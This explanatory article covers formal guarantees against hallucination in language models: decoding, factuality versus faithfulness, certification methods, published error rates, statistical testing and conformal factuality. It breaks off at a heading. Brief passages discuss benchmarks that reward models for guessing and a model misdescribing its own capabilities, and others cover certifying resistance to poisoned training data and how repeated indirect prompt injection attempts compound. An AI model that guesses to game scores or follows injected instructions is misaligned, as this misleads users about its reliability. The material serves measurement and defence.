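# Formal guarantees against hallucination in language model outputs

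## What hallucination is and what a guarantee against it must state

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. A hallucination is a fluent statement by such a model that is false, or that lacks support in the text or database the model should follow. Developers have many ways to make hallucinations rarer, and they usually measure the improvement on a test set. A formal guarantee, by contrast, is a proven statement about outputs that nobody has seen yet. Some guarantees bound the share of wrong answers, while others rely on a proof attached to each answer, which a separate program can check. "Certified-correct decoding" can be used as a general term for any procedure that releases text only with a proof or a proven bound on its errors.

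### From probabilities to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *CSV-Decode* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

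In an invented example, a model completing the prompt "The capital of Australia is" has only three possible tokens: Canberra, with a logit of 3.0, Sydney, with 2.0, and Melbourne, with 0.4. The exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.5, which add up to 29.0, so the probabilities are 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "Sydney" in about one answer out of four. Sampling with a temperature setting between 0 and 1 falls between the two. At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises Canberra to 0.88 and lowers Sydney to 0.12. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next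 one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The logits reflect the model's training text and are not checked against a map. If enough of that text had named Sydney as the capital, Sydney could have the higher logit, and greedy decoding would then write "Sydney" every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Greedy decoding would have produced the same date each time without adding any knowledge of the birthday.

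### False, or merely unsupported

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They also mention another common definition, text that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Alansari and Luqman (2025) combine these two distinct definitions in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, where content is a hallucination if it is factually inaccurate or if external evidence does not support it.

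In one of the survey's examples, a model is given a passage stating that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it dates the painting to the 17th century. The date is false, and the passage does not contain it. If the passage were instead a museum leaflet that gave the 17th century as the date, a summary that repeated the date would be faithful to the leaflet but factually wrong, while one that silently changed it to the early 16th century would be correct but unfaithful. Which summary counts as a hallucination depends entirely on the reference, meaning the text or body of facts against which someone judges the answer. An editor who wants to know what the leaflet contains needs the faithful summary, while a visitor who wants to know about the painting needs the correct one.

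In their survey, Alansari and Luqman follow earlier work by Huang and colleagues in distinguishing factuality, which is measured against the world, from faithfulness, which is measured against the user's input. The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are less dependable because "extrinsic" is defined in different ways. Alansari and Luqman agree with Kalai and colleagues that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source or prompt. For Alansari and Luqman, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, and the addition may well be true. In their example, a model answers a question about *Pride and Prejudice* correctly but adds that the author "completed the manuscript in 1797". For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so a true addition is not a hallucination.

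The two yardsticks agree only when the training data contain no errors, as Kalai and colleagues assume for their proofs. A false statement then cannot have any grounding in the data. Real collections of text contain plenty of errors. A system that answers from a company's files can at best be faithful to those files, and anyone who wants truth from it must also assume that the files are right.

Some failures fall outside both. The survey counts it as a hallucination when a user asks for a one-sentence summary and gets a paragraph, but this is a failure to follow instructions, and the whole paragraph may be true. Fiction, conversely, is full of false statements that nobody wants removed. The specification for a guarantee about truth has to exclude these cases explicitly.

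### The five parts of a guarantee

The specification is the exact condition that an output must meet to count as correct. It must state whether outputs are judged for truth or faithfulness, and whether the judgement applies to whole texts or individual claims. Kalai and colleagues count a whole text as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. Suppose a system writes answers with twenty claims each, and each claim is independently true with probability 0.98. Its error rate is about 33% under that rule, but 2% if claims are counted individually.

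A guarantee must also state which questions it covers and how strong it is, and both are easiest to see in symbols. Here x is a question, y is an output, and C(x, y) means that y meets the specification as an answer to x. Capital X and Y are a question and an output chosen at random.

| In words | Logical form | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| For every question, every output the system can produce is correct | for all x, and all y the system can produce for x: C(x, y) | No incorrect output |
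| For every question, the output is probably correct | for all x: P(C(x, Y)) ≥ 1 − α | An unlucky draw on any question |
| Over the whole run of questions, outputs are correct at a stated rate | P(C(X, Y)) ≥ 1 − α | Failure on an entire topic, if the topic is rare enough |
| This output is correct | C(x₀, y₀) for one given pair | Anything at all on other questions |
| For every question, each forbidden text is rare | for all x, and all y in a forbidden set F: P(y given x) ≤ ε | Many forbidden texts whose small probabilities add up |

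The number α is the error rate that the guarantee tolerates. What the probability P is taken over matters as much as the value of α. In the row "for every question, the output is probably correct", only the decoder's sampling is random. Greedy decoding removes that randomness, so each question has one output, which is correct with probability 1 or 0, and the guarantee becomes the certain one in the row above. In the row for the whole run of questions, the question is also random, which makes the guarantee much easier to meet. Suppose that a system answers 900 geography questions correctly and gets half of 100 questions about drug doses wrong. It meets a 95% guarantee over all 1,000 questions, even though a patient who asks about a dose has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

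A 95% rate over many questions also doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is correct. The rate describes the procedure that produced the answer, and once the question and answer are fixed, the answer is either correct or not. Only a guarantee of the form "this output is correct" applies to an individual answer, and it needs evidence for that answer, such as a machine-checked proof.

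The table's last row comes from *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* by Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), who want to keep chatbots on topic. The bound applies to each forbidden text separately, but it is easy to mistake for an overall probability of error. Emde and colleagues imagine a deployer whose system handles ten requests a second and who can tolerate one response per year from a test set of forbidden ones, and they recommend an ε of about one in a billion. Ten requests a second make about 315 million a year, so any one forbidden text would appear at most about 0.3 times a year. For a set of 1,000 forbidden texts, each at the limit, the same ε allows about 315 incidents a year. Emde and colleagues write down the sum over all forbidden texts but set it aside as intractable, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

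Every proof also rests on assumptions, and when one fails, the guarantee lapses without any visible sign. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker (2026), gives an example. An older method could certify that an attacker who tampers with a few training examples cannot change a given prediction. When this method is applied to the tenth token of an answer, its proof assumes that the first nine are fixed. An attacker who can change the third token breaks that assumption, so the certificate for the tenth is unsound. In statistical guarantees, the weakest assumption is usually that new questions resemble old ones. Conformal prediction, for example, sets a threshold using examples that someone has already judged, and its guarantee requires the new question to be of the same kind as those examples.

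Finally, a guarantee must address usefulness, because otherwise a system that answers every question with "I don't know" would satisfy it. Such a system makes no claims, so it makes no false ones. It meets the strictest form in the table for every question, with certainty and without any assumptions about its training data. It also meets every weaker promise about error, with α set to zero. Kalai and colleagues set out to prove that models trained on text will make errors, so they first have to deal with two that make none. One is this system, which always abstains, and the other recites passages from an error-free collection. They point out that both fail at the basic task of a language model, which is to match the distribution of the text it learned from.

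The more practical way to rule out a system that always abstains is to allow abstention but require a minimum answer rate. For example, a guarantee could state that at most 5% of questions receive a false answer and at least 80% receive an answer. Counting only true and responsive answers as correct would also rule out such a system, but then no system could meet a guarantee covering every question, since some questions have answers that no record contains.

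A system could satisfy even this without being useful. It could answer 80% of questions with remarks such as "Canberra is a city", and a summariser that copies out its source in full is perfectly faithful. The measure of usefulness therefore has to account for what the answers contain as well as how many there are. Researchers often prove the bound on errors but measure usefulness only by experiment. Emde and colleagues, for example, prove a bound on how often forbidden text appears and run experiments to measure how often their system rejects legitimate requests.

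In logicians' terms, a method that filters a model's output is sound if every statement it passes meets the specification, and complete if every statement that meets the specification can pass. A filter that blocks everything is sound but as incomplete as possible, and one that passes everything is complete but only as sound as the model. Builders of real systems usually give up some completeness to gain soundness, by discarding true statements they cannot verify. Completeness does not guarantee usefulness, because a model behind a complete filter may still produce only platitudes. An incomplete filter can be very useful if few people need the statements it blocks.

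### Certificates of other properties

Several recent methods described with words like "certified" or "provable" offer real guarantees with precise specifications, but those specifications have little to do with whether the output is correct.

CSV-Decode, by Liu and colleagues, is designed to save computation. Computing a logit for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of work. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the layer that does this has over 600 million parameters. CSV-Decode sorts the vocabulary in advance into clusters of tokens with similar internal vectors. At each step, it computes a ceiling that no logit in a given cluster can exceed. The ceiling is the score of the cluster's centre, plus the cluster's radius times the length of the model's current state vector, plus the largest fixed offset of any token in the cluster. If the ceiling is below the best candidates found so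 far, the method can skip the whole cluster without missing any of the top tokens. A looser version guarantees that the approximate probabilities are within a distance ε of the exact ones. Liu and colleagues report that decoding runs two to three times faster. Both guarantees concern fidelity to the model's own probabilities, so if the model ranks Sydney first, the method certifies that ranking whether or not Sydney is the correct answer.

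*PACT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for diffusion language models, which begin with a blank answer and fill in several positions at each step. Filling in more positions at once is faster but riskier. Earlier rules decided how many tokens to write by looking at the probability of the most likely token for each position. Sampling may draw a much less likely token, and these rules did not account for this. PACT draws the tokens first, sorts them from most to least probable, and keeps as many as it can while the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and drawn tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41, so PACT writes three tokens and leaves the fourth position blank. A further rule keeps the chosen positions apart, because neighbouring words depend on each other.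 Li and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can write more tokens in a step.

Their results also show that output can meet such a certificate and still be wrong. With the threshold at 0.5, LLaDA-8B solved 36.0% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, compared with 38.3% when it wrote one token at a time. Nearly two thirds of the programs failed even though every step that wrote two or more tokens met the bound. Li and colleagues do find that quality follows the probability of the tokens actually written, so the certificate helps preserve the model's existing ability but can't add to it.

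The domain certificates of Emde and colleagues relate more closely to what an answer says. Their system, VALID, pairs a capable general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The general model generates an answer, and VALID rejects it if the general model gives it a far higher probability than the guide does. VALID then requests another answer, up to a set number of tries, after which it abstains. In one of their examples, the general model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic text and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The ratio per token is therefore 2 for the on-topic text and 10 for the off-topic text, and a limit of 4 separates them.

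The guarantee follows because VALID releases a text only if the general model's probability for it is at most the guide's probability multiplied by the limit once for each token. Allowing several tries multiplies the chance of release by at most the number of tries. For the off-topic text, with ten tokens and five tries, the bound is about 5 in 10¹⁴. No prompt can raise this bound, because the guide's probability does not depend on the user's prompt. Tightening the limit lowers the bound but also rejects more legitimate answers. The definition covers every forbidden text, but nobody can list them all, so Emde and colleagues establish the certificate for a finite data set of them.

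A medical chatbot with this certificate will almost never produce a given piece of tax advice from that data set. It may still state that aspirin is an antibiotic, in fluent medical prose that is quite probable under the guide. The definition permits any forbidden set, so the set could in principle include false statements. The guide would then have to assign those statements low probability, and training it on a lot of medical text does not ensure that.

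Ghitu and Wicker certify resistance to poisoned training data, meaning data into which an attacker has slipped bad examples. The basic method splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. In the worst case, one altered example changes one model's vote. If the leading token has 70 votes and the runner-up has 25, an attacker must alter at least 23 examples to change the outcome. Ghitu and Wicker call this resistance stability. They add a second property, validity, which means that no attacker within a given budget can bring about a particular harmful output. In their example of advice on cleaning a surface, changing the first word from "You" to "To" does little harm, but changing bleach and water to bleach and ammonia does a great deal.

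An answer can be "valid" in this sense and still be false. If the 70 votes were for Sydney, the ensemble's answer would be certified and stable but wrong. Kalai and colleagues use "valid" differently, for text without errors.

### A system that can only choose a label

Classifiers, which cannot write sentences, are a useful test of the distinctions above. Kapiczyński's Polish workshop abstract, *Problem halucynacji dużych modeli językowych w zadaniach klasyfikacyjnych*, describes how an ordinary classifier's architecture fixes the set of possible answers, so the program can pick the wrong label but cannot invent a new one. A language model given a list of labels in its prompt can technically still write something that is not on the list, because the list is only an instruction.

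In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial system of the closed kind. A developer sends Jev a text and some questions, and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for a yes/no question, a set of probabilities for a choice among given options, or a score on a given scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). TypeSafe AI's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate, because the developer defines the possible outputs in advance and the model never makes type errors.

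This guarantee has more of the five parts than most. It covers every input, holds with certainty, and does not depend on abstention. Its weakness is the specification, which requires only that the output belong to the permitted set. A permitted label can still be false, as when a bank's software files a message under "lost card" and the customer has not lost a card. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, Jev does not make up statements in the way chatbots do, but it can still misclassify information. Almeida's "can't" is therefore correct only if it refers to invented statements and not to all errors. Whether a wrong label counts as a hallucination is debatable, because the definition requires a fluent statement and a label is barely a statement, but the error can still leave a customer's lost card unblocked.

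Restricting a model to a closed set of outputs does not by itself prevent falsehoods, because every language model already works with a closed set of tokens. Meta's Llama 3, for example, can only emit tokens from its vocabulary of 128,256, but it can combine them into false sentences. A system that could only choose among verified sentences would never assert a falsehood, but when asked for the capital of Australia, it could still reply that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand. Whether that counts as correct depends on whether the specification requires a true sentence or a true answer to the question. A closed set can also force an error, as when a system must label a message but none of the labels fits and there is no "none of these" option.

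Users of Jev need a promise about how often its labels are right, and the firm offers one in the form of calibrated probabilities. If a system is calibrated, about 70% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that calibration depends on the population of cases as well as the model. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so its probabilities may be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

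A small test supports his point. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, ran the system for a software firm on public data with 77 possible labels. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it reported a confidence of 1.0, and 44% of the time when it reported between 0.6 and 0.7. This is one test on one data set. Islam also found that a single correction, fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the error by a third. The correction needed labelled messages from the same population, a requirement that TypeSafe's promise does not state.

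## Why a low measured error rate is not a guarantee

Chatbot developers seldom publish a guarantee with all five parts. They publish measured error rates instead, which can support a guarantee about the next answer only under further assumptions that often fail.

### How developers make hallucinations rarer

One common method is retrieval. The system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and copies the best matches into the prompt, so a question about Australia's capital reaches the model with a paragraph about Canberra. This helps only if the search finds the right passage and the passage is true. Even then, models can still write unsupported claims, as Mohandas (2026) points out in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*. In the best-known measurement of such systems, Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that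 commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, but those rates are a poor guide to the tools on sale in 2026.

Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

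Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts three for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining to answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above 0.75. In one test, according to OpenAI figures reported by Particle News, GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. If the rest were right, GPT-5 scored 22% and o4-mini 24%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate. Even under the three-point penalty, a model should give any answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and one in five of those answers will be wrong.

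Another method asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. If each sample is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the majority of eleven samples is right about 92% of the time. But if each sample gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.7, the majority gives that wrong answer about 92% of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Every answer was 2 or 3, so no vote among them could have produced the right number, which is 1.

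Detectors use disagreement among samples as a warning. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues detected hallucinations using semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across different meanings. The method groups the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" count as the same answer, and sums −p log₂ p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the samples. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups of one, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a detector could flag them. The method can catch facts that a model invents afresh each time, but it misses repeated errors because ten samples that all read "Sydney" have an entropy of zero.

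Mohandas makes the same criticism of retrieval, training on human feedback, detectors and agreement among samples. They lower the average error rate, but none sets a limit on how often the answers that reach the user are wrong.

### Published error rates in 2025 and 2026

Some of the lowest rates come from tests that resemble ordinary use. According to Aigazine's account of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the model's "Thinking" version got 0.8% of its claims wrong on thousands of prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, as graded by an AI model with web access. In a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, five models with web access had average error rates from 0.6% to 5.7% on three tests of long factual answers.

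Rates for summaries are similar. The company Vectara gives models short news documents to summarise and counts the summaries that add information not in the original. This count measures faithfulness to the document, not truth. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* lists rates from Vectara's 2025 leaderboard ranging from about 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 4.9% for GPT-5 mini.

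Harder questions produce much higher error rates. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, citing a New York Times report. OpenAI's chart covers five models, including o3, and none has a rate above 5.7%. The same model's measured rate can therefore differ more than fivefold when the test and working conditions change.

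Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was asked questions in twelve languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It answered 12.1% of them wrongly and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 system card. If it answered the other 32.7% correctly, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted.

A single model's error rate also depends on its settings. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for the model on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. At low reasoning effort, where the model does little intermediate work before answering, it erred on 16.7% of prompts, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. At maximum effort, it erred on 4.3%, compared with about 22% for its predecessor. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила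 GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports that OpenAI stresses the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations.

Sometimes it is unclear what a reported error rate measures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports rates on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not describe the benchmark's questions in the announcement, but it lists the result under alignment and separately reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The two benchmark rates differ by almost the same factor, so the benchmark may measure false claims about the model itself rather than about the world.

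### What a random sample can promise

A test result can support a statistical guarantee about the error rate. Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from those that users ask, runs a fixed system on them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

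If a model makes no errors on a test of 300 questions, the result supports an upper bound of about 1% on its true error rate, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would show no errors.

Certifying a very low error rate requires a very large test. To certify a rate of at most one error in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 answers with no mistakes. If an expert takes five minutes to check each answer, the grading takes 2,500 hours. If the test allows one mistake, the bound is about 4.7/n, and the same guarantee requires about 47,000 answers. The tester must also fix the size of the test in advance, because these formulas do not hold if the tester keeps adding questions until the result looks good.

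Defenders of testing can fairly reply that this is a formal guarantee. It covers a stated population and a fixed system, has a proven level of confidence, and requires no theory of why the model makes mistakes. In the earlier table's terms, it bounds the error rate over the whole run of questions. If a library draws 3,000 questions at random from its enquiry desk and a chatbot answers them all correctly, the library has good grounds to promise an error rate below 0.1% on enquiries of that kind. It may need no stronger guarantee as long as the enquiries and the chatbot stay the same.

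Published scores often lack the information that the calculation requires. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the launch page first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% about three hours later, and as 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. That variation can be as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told her that such late changes are not unusual, but he would like companies to report what they changed.

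Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of test items. Readers need that number to compute a confidence interval for the measured error rate. With 500 randomly chosen items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 6.3%. With 5,000 items, the interval narrows to about 3.7% to 4.8%.

The scores in OpenAI's announcement are also the best that each model achieved at any effort setting, and choosing the best of several results invalidates the calculation even if nobody means to mislead. Suppose that ten versions of a system all have a true error rate of 2%, and a tester gives each version its own 150 random questions. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no errors, which the 3/n rule allows, but the chance that at least one of the ten makes no errors is about 39%. A developer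 who announces only that version's result, with a bound of 2%, is claiming far more confidence than the tests support. The tester can correct for this by using a 99.5% confidence level for each version, which raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n.

### When use no longer matches the test

The bound applies to the mix of questions that the tester sampled from. Suppose a system gets 1% of common questions wrong and 20% of unusual ones. If unusual questions make up 5% of the test, the measured error rate is just under 2%. If they make up 30% of what users ask, the same system gets 6.7% of users' questions wrong.

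Most benchmarks are not random samples of real use. A test built from difficult prompts may overstate the everyday error rate, while one built from short, clean documents may understate it for a company with long, messy files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety tests for teenage users concentrate on hard cases and do not estimate how often failures occur in typical use. OpenAI adds, about its tests of whether Astra respects its users' intentions, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Both warnings concern behaviour other than factual error, but they also apply to tests made of factual questions.

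The system can also change without a change of name. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the version available to developers, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the tested models because it has different instructions and tools.

New versions of a model sometimes make more errors. In Aigazine's figures, the share of wrong claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. PC Gamer gives a rate of 33% for o3, more than twice that of the earlier o1. A bound established for one version therefore doesn't apply to its replacement. To establish a bound of one error in 10,000 for the new version by the same method, the tester has to grade another 30,000 answers.

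Hostile users cause a more serious mismatch. A random sample weights each question by how often ordinary people ask it, but a hostile user searches for questions that make the system fail. Questions with a false premise are easy to try first. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 80% on a test of such questions, so it failed on roughly one in five.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. These tests measured whether the model followed the malicious instructions, but the same arithmetic applies to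 someone trying to extract a false statement.

### How errors accumulate in a long answer

Even when a test perfectly matches real use, a low error rate per claim can produce a high error rate per answer. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). For 95% of such answers to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.17%.

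Errors in the same answer are rarely independent. A model that gives the wrong birth date for a novelist may then get her age at every publication wrong. Suppose each answer contains 30 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong. If every answer with an error is wrong throughout, only 1% of answers contain an error. If no answer contains more than one error, 30% do. A published rate per claim is compatible with any figure between these extremes, so someone who needs whole answers to be right should measure the share of answers that contain no errors.

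Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If every major error was also an incorrect claim, the responses must have contained at least seven claims on average. Errors would be more likely in longer documents. At the same 0.8% rate, and with independent errors, a report of 100 claims would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

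### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Many systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, and a developer might release only the answers with high scores. Mohandas describes a case in which this does not help, even though the scores are calibrated. A system is wrong 10% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.9 or lower releases every answer, and a higher threshold releases nothing. If the developer can tolerate only 5% errors, no threshold meets that target and still lets the system answer.

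A second system might give half its answers a score of 0.99 and the other half 0.81, and be right at exactly those rates. It is as accurate overall as the first system, at 90%, and as well calibrated, but unlike the first system's scores, its scores help separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.95 releases half of its answers, and only 1% of those are wrong.

Mohandas concludes that calibration alone does not control risk, but exact calibration would limit errors among released answers. A threshold of 0.95 would keep them to at most 5%, because the answers at each released score would be right at least 95% of the time. In the identical-confidence case, the threshold would meet that limit by releasing nothing. Real scores are only roughly calibrated, as Islam's test of Jev showed, and developers check them on test questions, so the limit depends on the same assumptions as any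 other measured rate. Conformal methods provide a proven bound for their threshold without assuming that the scores are calibrated. If right and wrong answers have the same scores, however, these methods can also meet a strict target only by withholding almost everything.

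## Removing claims until the error rate is bounded

A long answer often contains a few false claims among many true ones, so withholding the whole answer also discards the true ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed removing only the claims that look least reliable. Their method, conformal factuality, uses examples already judged for accuracy to decide how much to remove. If a developer sets a target of 90%, for example, the shortened answers will be entirely true at least 90% of the time, on average over questions of the same kind as the examples.

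The method works because a vaguer answer is easier to get right. Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if a reference entails it, meaning the answer must be true if the reference is. The reference can be a Wikipedia article or even everything a person can find through Google. In their example, the reference gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. An answer that names the wrong Kentucky town is not entailed, but it becomes correct if the system deletes the town and leaves only the state. Any reference entails an answer with no claims, so deleting enough claims always produces a correct answer.

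### Setting the threshold

The developer starts with a calibration set of n questions of the kind that users will ask. The language model answers them all, and the procedure then has six steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into short claims that a person can judge separately.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
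3. A person labels each claim in the calibration answers as supported by the reference or not.
4. For each calibration question, the developer finds the lowest threshold from which every retained set of claims is true. If the system keeps only the claims that score above this threshold, or above any higher one, it keeps nothing false.
5. The developer sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
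6. For each new question, the system splits and scores the answer in the same way, drops every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold, and merges the rest into prose.

The threshold in step 4 is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose an answer states that Lincoln was the 16th president, that he led the Union in the Civil War and that he was born in Idaho, with scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40. Only the Idaho claim is false, so the threshold is 0.40. If that claim had scored 0.92, the threshold would be 0.92, and removing it would also remove the true claim about the Civil War. An answer without false claims has the lowest possible threshold.

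Mohri and Hashimoto compared several scoring functions. In the most successful, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many support each claim. A simpler one uses the confidence that GPT-4 reports for the claim. The guarantee holds for any scoring function, even one that assigns random scores, because a bad function leads to high thresholds that leave little text.

### Why the bound holds

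The theorem assumes that the calibration questions and the new question, with their reference answers, are exchangeable. This means that any order of the n + 1 examples is as probable as any other, which is true if the developer and the users draw their questions at random from the same source. It also assumes that no two thresholds are equal and that α is at least 1/(n + 1). Then

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer to the new question is entirely true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

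The upper bound also requires that removing claims never makes a correct answer incorrect. Claims that a person can judge one at a time satisfy this condition.

To prove the theorem, we suppose that someone has labelled the new answer too, which gives the new question its own threshold. Because the examples are exchangeable, this threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 thresholds, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). In that case, at most k − 1 calibration thresholds lie below it, so the kth smallest calibration threshold lies above it. The system uses that kth threshold, which therefore removes every false claim from the new answer. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α, which proves the lower bound.

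If the new question's threshold is not among the k smallest, the system's threshold lies below it and at least one false claim survives. The probability of an entirely true answer is therefore exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, and therefore less than 1/(n + 1) to the probability. The proof does not use the new answer's labels or any assumption about how the language model works.

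With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the system uses the 18th smallest threshold. If the three largest thresholds are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.91, the 18th is 0.82. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.96, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.33, the system drops the last two. A false claim survives only if it scores above 0.82, which happens when the new question's own threshold would rank 19th or 20th among all 20. By the theorem, the share of entirely true answers is between 90% and 95%, and here it is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding.

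The upper bound limits how much more cautious the method can be than the developer asked. It doesn't hold when the model already exceeds the target. If 95% of a model's answers contain no false claims and the target is 80%, most thresholds tie at the lowest possible value. The system then removes nothing, and 95% of the answers remain correct.

A strict target needs a large calibration set. For 99.9%, the position k = ⌈0.999(n + 1)⌉ must not exceed n, because there are only n thresholds. With 998 questions, 0.999 × 999 is 998.001, which rounds up to 999, and there is no 999th threshold. With 999 questions, k is 999 and the system uses the largest threshold. The minimum is therefore 999 questions for 99.9%, compared with 99 for 99% and 9 for 90%. Because the system uses the largest threshold at the minimum, a single confident falsehood can determine the threshold for all future answers. If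 one of the 999 answers repeats a popular myth and the myth gets the highest possible score, the system has to remove every claim from every future answer.

Random testing, by comparison, needs about 3,000 answers without a mistake to establish an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Conformal factuality needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It bounds only the average error rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. When there are no ties, about 37% of possible sets of 999 questions produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 0.1%. With 19 questions and a 90% target, about 8% of sets produce a threshold that leaves fewer than 80% of answers entirely true. The developer has only one set and cannot tell whether its threshold misses the target. The error rate is also averaged over questions, so the theorem gives no bound for any particular topic or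 question.

### What survived of GPT-4's answers

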